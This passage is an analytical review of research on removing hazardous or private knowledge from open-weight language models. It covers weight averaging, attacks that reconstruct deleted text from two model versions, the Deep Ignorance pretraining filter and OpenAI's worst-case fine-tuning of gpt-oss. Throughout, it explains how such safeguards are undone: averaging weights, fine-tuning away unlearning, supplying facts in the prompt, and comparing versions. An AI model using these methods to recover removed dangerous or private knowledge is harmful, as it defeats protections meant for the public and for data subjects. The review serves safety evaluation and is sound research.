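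A developer who receives a steady stream of requests therefore has reason to keep the weights close to the original, but the findings of Siddiqui and colleagues are a reason to move them further away. Casper and colleagues report a similar trade-off in language models, where safeguards that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

### A release that combines an improvement with a removal

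If the cleaned version differs from the original only in what the developer removed, someone who wants the removed knowledge has no reason to average the two sets of weights. The original has all of that knowledge, and the average has at most as much.

But developers rarely publish a new version just to remove something. Suppose that a new release is better at programming and no longer knows how to make a certain poison. Its weights can be written as

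new version = original + improvement + removal,

where the last two terms are changes to the weights. Averaging it with the original gives

mixed = original + a × improvement + a × removal.

At a = 0.5, the mixture equals the original weights plus half the improvement and half the removal. The user cannot scale the two changes separately because the new file contains only their sum.

Making half the change to the weights need not produce half the change in behaviour. Suppose a model has just two weights, both 1.0 in the original. The improvement raises the first to 1.4, and the removal lowers the second to 0.2. At a = 0.5, the weights are 1.2 and 0.6. If the model can still describe the poison as long as the second weight is at least 0.4, the user can go up to a = 0.75 and get three quarters of the change that improves programming while losing none of the knowledge. Neither published file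 offers that combination. The user can find the right a without any training by trying a few values.

In this case, the release gives the person more than one new model. They can also use any working mixture of the old and new weights, and the best mixture may be more useful than the original. If so, the release helps the person the removal was meant to stop.

The example is simplified, because if the developer trains for the improvement and the removal together, the total change is not simply the sum of two separate ones. Tang and colleagues make this point about their own method, which is designed to identify and subtract the part of a fine-tuned model's changes that belongs to the forget set. They define the retained part as whatever is left, and do not assume that separate training would have produced the same two parts. The improvement might also appear only late on the path, so the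 user would lose the knowledge before gaining much.

Running both models is an easier way to benefit from both files than averaging them. The user can ask the original about the poison and give its answer to the new model to work on. Averaging has an advantage only when a task needs the old knowledge and the new skill at every step, which makes passing text back and forth too clumsy. A program can also combine the two models' predictions as they generate text, without changing the weights.

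A barrier between the two versions would prevent simple averaging, so it can keep people from combining the improvement with the old knowledge. It doesn't affect the original weights, which remain public, and it blocks only the straight line between the two models. Cheng and Amiri describe curved paths that can connect two models through a trained midpoint, and Crisostomi presents a method for aligning networks that started from different random weights so that averaging them makes sense. Both take more skill than plain averaging, so a barrier would stop casual experimenters more reliably than a professional team.

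For most developers, this protection is probably not worth several points of accuracy. If they have to give up much of the new version's improvement to stop anyone from combining it with the old knowledge, ordinary users get a worse model to guard against a few people who can run both models anyway. Developers who retrain on filtered data, the method used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), might get a barrier without trying, as happened with the retrained image classifier.

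### Evidence from language models

A classifier with 11 million weights that chooses among ten labels is much smaller and simpler than a language model with billions of weights. Cheng and Amiri tested language models directly by interpolating between original and unlearned models and evaluating the results on MUSE, a set of unlearning tests that use books and news articles. MUSE measures, among other things, how much of the text a model can reproduce word for word and how well it answers questions about the content.

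For much of the path from the original weights to the unlearned ones, the mixture could behave almost like the original, and strong forgetting began only once the weights had moved far enough. The ability to repeat the text word for word faded before knowledge of the content did. This supports the threshold in the two-weight example. Someone who averages the two files could move a good distance towards the new version and keep most of the old knowledge, especially if they want the facts rather than the exact wording. Cheng and Amiri were studying how unlearning works and did not combine the removal with an improvement, so nobody has yet shown how much of an improvement such a mixture would keep.

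They also looked for barriers between pairs of unlearned models and found that these shrank as the models got larger. For the smallest forget set, the largest barrier on the forgetting measures fell from 18.1 points in a model with 1 billion weights to 7.5 in one with 8 billion. The larger models had smaller barriers partly because unlearning had worked less well on them. These results compare two unlearned versions rather than an unlearned version and its original, but they give no reason to expect that larger barriers will protect larger models.

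The contrast with retraining is less well tested. Cheng and Amiri found that most unlearned language models were not smoothly connected to a retrained one when judged by what they had forgotten. Of the methods they tested, only Negative Preference Optimization was similar to retraining. They did not interpolate between the original and the retrained model, where Siddiqui and colleagues found their barrier.

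Another study makes averaging look less useful. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined knowledge that language models lose by accident when developers train them further. They counted questions that a model answered correctly before the extra training and wrongly afterwards. Then they averaged the weights of three further-trained models with the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that the models had started from, to see whether this would restore the lost answers. The three were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model specialised in programming, and OpenThinker-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, which had learned to reason step by step.

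Averaging did not reliably undo the forgetting. For the programming model and OpenThinker3, mixing in even a small share of the older weights worsened the results, severely for OpenThinker3. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but also forgot some things. Harmon and colleagues suggest that their models' weights may have drifted further apart than is usual in merging research. They also merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier work often combined eight or more.

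We can infer little from this result about a model whose developer has only removed knowledge, because unlearning can change the weights very little. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that language models can regain unlearned knowledge when someone rounds their weights to fewer digits, as people do to save memory. They suspect that unlearning changes the weights so little that rounding erases the changes. Their own image classifiers did not regain anything this way.

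The Qwen result is more relevant to the bundled release. The danger is greatest when fairly light training has produced an improvement that people want, though nobody has measured how common such releases are. A large improvement usually takes a lot of training, which may move the weights too far for averaging to work. A small improvement may leave the two versions easy to average but give the user little reason to do so.

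### Older checkpoints as a tool for removal

Developers can also remove knowledge by doing arithmetic on weights. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a system that unlearns by merging two complementary models. Cheng and Amiri averaged several unlearned models that lay along one path, and the unlearning persisted through fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text much better than it did in a single unlearned model.

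Old weights can help too. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, propose a method called Model State Arithmetic, which uses a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted data. They fine-tune this checkpoint on the forget set and record how its weights change. Then they subtract that change from the finished model:

unlearned = final model − α × (checkpoint after fine-tuning − checkpoint before).

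The number α sets how much to subtract. The checkpoint has not yet learned the forget set, so its response to that data should give a cleaner measure of the data's effect than the finished model's response. The method matched or beat existing ones on several tests. Checkpoints saved shortly before the model trained on the unwanted data worked best, but one saved hundreds of billions of words or word pieces earlier could also be effective.

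The developer can't publish the old checkpoint instead, because it lacks everything the model learned afterwards. But where early checkpoints are public, as they are for the OLMo and Pythia families of language models, outsiders can use the method on their own copies if they have the forget set. Running the method backwards, by adding the change instead of subtracting it, would also require the forget set, and someone who already has that data has little need for a model to supply it.

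## An experiment on recovering deleted text from both versions

Someone with both versions of a model can compare their predictions without combining their weights. If the developer only removed certain texts, the predictions differ mainly because of those texts, and comparing them may recover more of the deleted text than the original model alone would. Publishing a cleaned version after the original is already public would then do harm, because it would help people recover what was removed.

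### How the comparison helps

A model memorises some training texts well enough to repeat them, and others only partly. Comparing the original model with the cleaned version helps recover the partly memorised ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deleted news story described "a retired teacher from Leeds". Given the words up to "from", the original model assigns a probability of 30% to "London" and 20% to "Leeds", because London appears in so many other stories. On its own, it would produce the wrong place. The cleaned version, trained without the story, assigns 32% to London and 2% to Leeds. London has nearly the same probability in both models, but Leeds is ten times as likely in the original, which suggests that the deleted story said Leeds.

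Unlike averaging, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two versions, so the resulting predictions give the deleted text an even higher probability than the original model does.

This kind of attack is older than today's language models. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) describes such attacks on several types of model, including text generators. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists the difference between the old and new models as one of two main sources of privacy risk in unlearning. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports using the change in a language model's weights to reconstruct deleted texts, in some cases with more than 80% accuracy. It also shows that someone who already has a text can check whether the developer deleted it,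 because the model's confidence in a deleted text drops sharply between versions. A person who asks a company to remove her messages may therefore reveal that the company had trained on them.

### Results with retrained models

Wu and colleagues tested the comparison on two open-weight language models, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and Meta's larger Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts to make the original version. To make the cleaned version, they fine-tuned the base model again without a random 10% of the texts, which is exact unlearning with respect to the fine-tuning data.

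The texts came from three standard test collections. The MUSE texts were BBC news articles, and TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors. WMDP is best known as a test of dangerous knowledge, but Wu and colleagues used only ordinary biology papers from it. The tester had the first half of each deleted text, or the question for TOFU, and tried to produce the rest. The table gives the share of deleted texts the tester recovered exactly.

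| Texts and model | Cleaned version alone | Original alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Having both versions increased recovery in all six cases. Recovery from Phi-1.5 more than doubled on MUSE and nearly tripled on WMDP. For Llama2-7B on MUSE, the gain was only 5.4 points, because 38.4% of the texts could already be recovered from the original alone.

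When Wu and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 for more passes over the texts and it memorised more, the gain from the second model shrank. They regard moderate memorisation as the realistic case, since a developer who wants a useful model stops training before it merely repeats its data. If the original had memorised nothing, there would be nothing to recover, so the comparison matters most when memorisation is moderate.

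The tester must also choose how strongly to exaggerate the difference between the models, and the best setting varied with the model and the amount of training. Wu and colleagues could check their settings against the true texts. An outsider could not, so a real attempt might recover somewhat less, although the settings that worked on MUSE also worked on the other two collections.

### Why perfect removal does not help

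The cleaned versions alone revealed almost nothing about the deleted text. The leak comes from comparing them with the originals, much as two published averages can together reveal one person's data. Suppose the average age of ten patients is 50, and after one leaves, the average of the other nine is 48. The ages add up to 500 before and 432 after, so the patient who left is 68. Neither average is enough to work this out alone, and the later one contains no information about the missing patient.

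Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, proved something similar for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. They removed one record, retrained the model completely and compared the two sets of weights. For a record x,

C × (weights before − weights after) = α × x,

where C is a table describing how the inputs vary together and α is a single number. Anyone who can estimate C from similar public data can therefore recover x almost perfectly. With only one such model, standard attempts to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data did little better than guessing. People who were safe in the crowd became visible by asking to leave it.

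More thorough removal can make the comparison more informative. Wu and colleagues repeated their TOFU test on Phi-1.5 with six kinds of approximate unlearning. Using the original alone, they recovered 7.0% of the deleted texts. Adding an exactly retrained version raised this to 12.0%, while adding an approximately unlearned version raised it only to between 7.3% and 9.0%. The approximate methods had damaged the model in general, so the difference between the versions reflected that damage as well as the deleted texts. The method that did the least damage gave the 9.0% result.

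### Recovery without knowing how a text begins

*TRACE* (2026) drops the strong assumption that the tester already has half of a deleted text. Approximate unlearning changes the weights that represent the words in the deleted texts. In most of the models tested, it leaves the weights for other words unchanged, so a tester can find which words the deleted texts contained by comparing the original weights with the edited ones.

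The experiments covered six approximate removal methods and models with up to 13 billion weights. When the developer had removed eight texts at a time from Llama2-7B, the attack recovered between 90% and 96% of them exactly, depending on the removal method and on whether the texts came from TOFU or MUSE. A control experiment used the same list of words but judged possible sentences with the original model alone, and recovered between 7.5% and 37.5%. Removing 128 texts at once made the attack harder, but it still recovered over 70%.

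These figures are high partly because the models were trained on the texts five times. With four passes, one method's recovery rate for TinyLlama, the smallest model, fell from 76% to 51%.

Exact retraining did much better in this test, where the attack recovered only 5% of the deleted texts with four passes. Wu and colleagues found that exact retraining leaked more than approximate unlearning, but their tester had the beginning of each text and needed a good cleaned model to compare with the original. Someone who starts with none of the text depends on the narrow traces left by a targeted edit, and full retraining probably hides these by changing the weights for many other words too. This limited evidence suggests that retraining protects fairly well against someone who doesn't know what the developer removed, and less well against someone who knows how the text begins. *TRACE* gives no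 matching figure for the original model alone, so it's unclear how much of the 5% came from comparing the two models.

### When the new release differs in other ways

A developer releasing a new version usually makes other changes besides deleting texts. Wu and colleagues imitated this by adding unrelated material on subjects such as law, physics and economics when they retrained Phi-1.5. Even when they added ten times as much text as they deleted, recovery fell only slightly and stayed well above the level reached with the original alone.

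The attack can also recover deleted text after some later changes to the unlearned model. In *TRACE*, compressing the weights of the cleaned Llama2-7B to four bits each left exact recovery at 95%. Setting half the weights to zero cut the average overlap between the recovered and true texts from 96% to 64%, but also undid part of the unlearning. Further fine-tuning on up to 500 retained texts weakened the attack without stopping it.

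But these changes are tiny compared with those between two generations of a model. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ten times the deleted text is about as much as the whole original collection, and both versions still started from the same base model. A successor trained from scratch on trillions of words would differ from the original for many reasons, and a few deleted texts would explain very little of the difference. If the new model also splits text into different word pieces, the two sets of predictions can't be compared directly.

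Both experiments also removed texts that the models had seen several times during fine-tuning, at the end of their training. A document that a model saw once in the middle of its main training run would probably affect the model less. Neither Wu and colleagues nor *TRACE* tested this or compared two successive commercial releases.

The evidence for this risk is therefore strongest when a developer publishes the same model with only a few texts removed, as it might after an individual's deletion request. The developer could instead hold deletions for the next major version, where they would be harder to isolate, but everyone would keep using the original until then.

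Another possible defence is differential privacy, which Bertran and colleagues recommend. It uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the trained model. Wu and colleagues tried noisy training on their cleaned version. When they added enough noise to reduce recovery to roughly the level of the original alone, the model was barely better than the untrained base at reproducing the texts it was supposed to keep. A formal guarantee would also have to cover the original, and noise can't be added to copies people have already downloaded.

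### Tests that assume the old model is gone

Much research on unlearning treats an attacker as unlikely to have both versions of a model. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call access to both "often unrealistic" because the new model typically overwrites the old one. A survey, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), makes the same point less strongly. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) brought back unlearned knowledge by fine-tuning on loosely related public texts, and they also do not assume that the attacker has the original model.

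Assuming that the attacker lacks the original is sensible for a closed model. It also makes Hu and colleagues' attack more impressive, since it works even when the original is gone. But a test that withholds the original from the attacker can't show that a cleaned open-weight model is safe while the original is still public. Even *TRACE* mainly addresses other settings, such as those where engineers and auditors can see a company's older versions.

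Exact unlearning, the usual standard of success, has the same limitation. Wu and colleagues' retrained models meet this standard by construction, but the tester still used them to help recover the deleted texts. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) called the standard "fundamentally flawed" as a measure of privacy for a different reason. People may choose what to delete after seeing how the model behaves, and the pattern of their requests can then reveal a deleted record even if the model is perfectly retrained.

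### Private records and general knowledge

The extra leak matters most for text that someone can't find elsewhere. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 invented patient records, fine-tuned a model on them and then retrained it without 100 of them. The tester knew details such as a patient's name, date of birth and date of visit. With the original alone, the tester's output exactly matched 14% of the deleted records, and with both versions it matched 21%. Removing the records therefore exposed seven more of them, although the model had been trained on the records 11 times, far more than in the other experiments.

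Removal still protected the patients from anyone who used only the cleaned version, which exposed none of these records. A person who switches to that version becomes 14 percentage points less likely to recover a given record, while a person who compares both versions becomes 7 points more likely to recover it. Total leakage would therefore increase only if more than twice as many people compared the versions as switched. That is very unlikely among ordinary users, but hardly any of them try to extract a stranger's medical record, and people who do try have a strong reason to keep both versions.

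General knowledge is different because the exact words rarely matter. Someone who wants to know how a disease spreads, or how to make a poison, can ask the original model in any phrasing and use any correct answer. If the original can answer correctly, recovering the sentence the answer came from adds little. Comparing the two versions could still help if the original had learned a rare technical detail only weakly. But Wu and colleagues used harmless biology papers and measured the recovery of exact wording, so their WMDP figures are not evidence that having both versions would make anyone better at building a weapon.

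## Deep Ignorance: filtered and unfiltered models published side by side

The most thorough way to keep general knowledge out of a model is to filter unwanted documents out of the training data before training the base model. *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, tests such a pretraining filter on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the project, with colleagues at both organisations and the University of Oxford.

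Deep Ignorance released one model trained on unfiltered data and others trained on filtered data. Anyone who wants the removed knowledge can download the unfiltered model, so the filtered ones don't keep it from anyone. But the experiment indicates what filtering could do in a later, more capable model that has no public unfiltered version.

### Eighteen public models

The Hugging Face page for EleutherAI's unfiltered model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 18 models. Fourteen were trained on filtered data. Two are unfiltered models to which the team later applied unlearning. The other two, the finished unfiltered model and a copy saved before the last phase of its training, have no safeguard.

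The team published both the filtered and unfiltered models for research. The models have the same design and training settings, so researchers can attribute differences in their behavior to the filter. EleutherAI also invites others to look for weaknesses in the filtered models by attacking them. None of the models is meant as a product. They don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves.

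Publishing the unfiltered model added little risk, because better models were already public. On WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, the unfiltered model answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, answered 72.4%. The questions also cover only background knowledge that is harmless in itself.

The team also published the unfiltered training data but withheld the filtered pretraining data as a precaution, because anyone with both could have compared them to find the removed documents.

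At one point, Hugging Face's page for the *Deep Ignorance* collection showed 407 downloads for the unfiltered model and 161 and 94 for the two main filtered ones. Researchers probably made most of these downloads, so the counts are weak evidence of which model the public would choose.

### How the filter works

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion contained more science and more questions with answers.

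The filter has two stages. To build the first, the team used a larger language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers that WMDP's makers had marked as relevant to biological weapons. They kept the 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to such papers. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the web documents and passed the rest without further checks.

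In the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier estimates the probability that each flagged document contains the unwanted biology. The team set the threshold for removal at about 1%, so a flagged document stays only if the classifier is almost certain it is harmless.

The team trained two main filtered models. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same with the web documents but used the classifier in the final phase of training, so they removed 4.96% of that phase's documents instead of 9.36%.

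Much of the removed text was harmless. In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant ones, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "bioinformatics", which are common in ordinary medicine and research. The harmless share was probably higher on the web, where relevant documents are rarer. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 50% for another model, the filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents. The classifier therefore rated about 31 million of the 35 million web documents that the strong filter removed as more likely harmless than not.

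Using both stages throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model, including the work of building the filter. That figure counts arithmetic operations and understates the machine time filtering took. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors, while training one model took about five days on 128. If all 80 were in use the whole time, filtering took about 18% as much processor time as training. But a developer can use the filtered data for several models, and the team expects that a better list of terms would send fewer documents to the classifier.

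### Scores before any attack

A model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all chose correctly on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions when shown only the answer options. Deep Ignorance therefore uses two stricter versions. One is a multiple-choice test without those 405 questions. In the other, the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Guessing scores 25% on both.

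The team compared filtering with Circuit Breakers, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on an unwanted topic, and with a strengthened version that trains the model against attempts to provoke the suppressed answers. The general average in the table covers four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options scored separately | General average | MMLU |
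|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% | 44.8% |
| Unfiltered, strengthened Circuit Breakers | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% | 42.7% |
| Weak filter, strengthened Circuit Breakers | 30.0% | 23.9% | 58.0% | 43.5% |

Filtering brought the scores close to guessing when the model could not compare the options. On the multiple-choice test, the weak filter removed only half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Part of the remaining advantage may come from skill at choosing between options. The filtered model doesn't seem to have scored lower just because it was less used to the format, since practice on about 99,000 other multiple-choice questions raised both models' scores by about two points.

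Before any attack, unlearning did better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and about as well on the other test. These scores alone give a developer no reason to prefer filtering.

The filter did little harm to general ability, as far as these tests can measure. The weak filter's average was higher, but most of the gain came from a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63% to 47% during the final phase of training. Since the score can change that much for reasons other than filtering, the gain is not good evidence that filtering helps. *Deep Ignorance* also acknowledges that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. A developer who wanted to offer the filtered model to doctors would need to check its medical knowledge separately.

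### Ten thousand steps of further training

Filtering withstood attempts to restore the knowledge much better than unlearning did. Deep Ignorance fine-tuned the models on WMDP's collection of relevant papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but remained clearly below the unfiltered one. The model with Circuit Breakers returned to the unfiltered model's level early in this training.

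Circuit Breakers also failed when the team fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special focus on biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This matters because people routinely fine-tune open-weight models. A company that adapts a filtered model to answer customers' questions won't restore the missing biology by accident, and neither will anyone who builds on the company's version.

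The 10,000 steps for filtering and the several hundred that Casper and colleagues give as the limit for unlearning come from different kinds of test, though they are often compared. The limit for unlearning comes from outside teams attacking other people's safeguards, and Casper and colleagues note that the developers of such safeguards often report resistance to thousands of examples or more. The 10,000 steps come from the filter's own developers. *Deep Ignorance* provides the fairer comparison because it subjected both kinds of model to the same attacks, and there too filtering did far better. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) put the limit for unlearning even lower, saying attackers can reverse it with fewer than 100 examples.

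Running ten thousand training steps is fairly easy. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that finding good training material is harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But the papers in this collection came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so an attacker would have to select them rather than write them. Truly dangerous material may be much harder to get, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

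### Why a model that never learned is harder to retrain

Unlearning usually leaves the knowledge in the weights and adds a change that keeps it from appearing in answers. *Deep Ignorance* quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training only has to undo that change, so even training on text about another subject can make the knowledge appear in answers again. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same in unlearned image classifiers.

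A filtered model has no suppressed knowledge to recover, so it has to learn the facts from documents the attacker supplies. The attack used far less text than the filter had removed. Assuming average length, the web documents that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be relevant would contain about 4.7 billion tokens, roughly 15 times as many as the attack used. An attacker with all that text could presumably close much more of the gap.

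The filtered models did improve with further training, so Casper overstated the result when he said, in the University of Oxford's announcement, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In its more careful summary of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI counts a model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered one after the attack. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little such data.

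The team also tried to strengthen the filtered models by adding false biology to their training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on other tests it was more likely to raise scores than lower them. The researchers suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from summaries of papers in the WMDP collection. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one.

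Circuit Breakers did prevent models from using the summaries, so combining it with a filter protects against more kinds of attack than either does alone. But fine-tuning can remove Circuit Breakers, and no model in the experiment withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

The test made things easy for the user because every summary contained the answer. In real use, someone has to find the right paper first, and *Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can search for it could also read it without the model's help. The model might still help by explaining the paper or connecting it with others. Human experts are better than beginners at finding technical information, and Casper and colleagues expect the same may be true of models. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

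If an older, unfiltered model is public, a user can ask it for the missing information and paste the answer into a newer filtered model, which may reason about it better. The experiment with summaries suggests that this would work when the older model's answer is right, but the answer will often be wrong on difficult points. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got more than half of the stricter multiple-choice questions wrong.

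### Where filtering works less well

Filtering seems to work best on a whole field of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that it has not produced durable safeguards against simpler tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests, or for narrower scientific topics. They also report that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to tell why results differ, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computation they used for filtering.

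*Deep Ignorance* examines one of these failures in two models with 1.7 billion weights from Maini and colleagues (2025), one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning made both comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of a model complying. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method but can be abusive or obedient without them. A filter can remove most documents that contain a particular set of facts, but the ability to insult someone comes from ordinary language.

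Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of computer security, where the skills for attack and defence overlap. Larger models may learn more from fewer examples, so they may need stricter filters. They may also be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one size of model, and only in English.

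Other teams provide some support. O'Brien reports in his online notes, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, that Anthropic has published a paper on pretraining filters with similar results. In a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call the curation and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

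That judgement is weaker independent evidence than the number of contributors suggests, because Casper was one of the lead writers. He also helped write the 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, and he and O'Brien are listed first and second on the review of open problems in open-weight models. They know this research well, but their agreement across several reports is not independent confirmation.

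### The next base model

Whether a filter denies anything to a person who wants the removed knowledge depends on what else that person can get. Let *o* be the usefulness for that purpose of the best model already public, *n* that of a new model trained without a filter, and *f* that of the same new model trained with one. The value of *f* should include whatever the person can add by fine-tuning or by putting information in the prompt. The filter then reduces what is available to the person by

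max(o, n) − max(o, f).

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* is public, so *o* is at least as large as *n*. If the filtered model is no more useful for the purpose than the unfiltered one, both terms equal *o* and the reduction is zero.

Now suppose a developer trains a much more capable model and publishes only the filtered version. Using invented scores for usefulness to the person, the old model scores 40, and the new one scores 70 without the filter and 30 with it. The person keeps using the old model and stays at 40 instead of rising to 70, so the filter makes a difference of 30 points. If pasting the old model's answers into the new one raises the filtered model's score, *f*, to 55, the filter still makes a difference of 15. The old model is as useful as before, but the filter prevents the person from getting the full benefit of progress since that model's release.

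For a developer about to train a new base model, filtering adds less than 1% to the computation. Cleaning an already public model in the same way would require a second full training run, which would have no effect on anyone who kept using the first version.

A developer can keep its own unfiltered version private but cannot control what others publish. If another company releases an unfiltered model worth 70, *o* rises to 70 and the filter no longer keeps anything from the person.

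## OpenAI's gpt-oss: measuring a new release against what is already public

To know what removing knowledge achieves, a developer has to compare its new model with every public model, not only with its own earlier weights, because another company's unfiltered model can cancel the effect of a filter.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, then compared it with models that people could already use. The results, reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

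### The worst-case study

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained it to do as well as possible in biology and computer security. OpenAI did not publish the resulting models.

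In biology, OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. Four tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding mistakes in experiments and answering long written questions. Most were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. Its lead over the open models was small:

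- On practical knowledge it was about level with Kimi K2.
- On mistakes in written procedures it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek.
- On long answers the differences from all three models were within the margin of error.
- On a new troubleshooting test it was clearly ahead of all three, and so was gpt-oss without the extra training.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a web browser. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

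They also tested whether fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level.

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's computer security skills only with o3's, so their study can't show how much gpt-oss added to what other open models offered. Gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test, and no model succeeded in simulated computer networks without hints. Extra training barely helped. Most failures came from managing time badly, mishandling tools or abandoning promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

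Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. gpt-oss's real lead was therefore probably smaller than the one they measured. This supports the decision to release it, but it also means that the models already public were more dangerous than their scores suggest.

Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that estimates of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The baseline for gpt-oss changed while OpenAI was measuring it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so SecureBio's tests cover only one of the three open rivals.

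### What OpenAI filtered out

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, especially content about hazardous biology, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

To see whether halving the biology data for gpt-oss had any effect, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two models reached similar scores after the researchers trained both not to refuse.

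Wallace and colleagues take this to mean that reducing the biology data was not an easy way to make the model safer, but also that an attacker might gain little by quickly training gpt-oss on more biology. They did not test the second idea, and they acknowledge elsewhere that restoring the filtered documents could improve the model further.

The comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the number of documents about a subject, and a model trained on half as many may still see each important fact several times. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, which held up much better, removed every flagged document. Casper and colleagues' conclusion that the gpt-oss filter was ineffective is therefore weak evidence against filters that remove nearly everything on a subject. Also, gpt-oss and o4-mini were not a matched pair like the *Deep Ignorance* models, so other differences between them could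 have hidden a small effect.

### Two conclusions from one small difference

A small lead over existing models makes a release look safe. It also makes removal look pointless, for the same arithmetical reason.

Let *o* again be the usefulness of the best public model for some harmful purpose, and *n* and *f* that of the new model without and with a removal. The marginal risk of releasing the new model without a removal is

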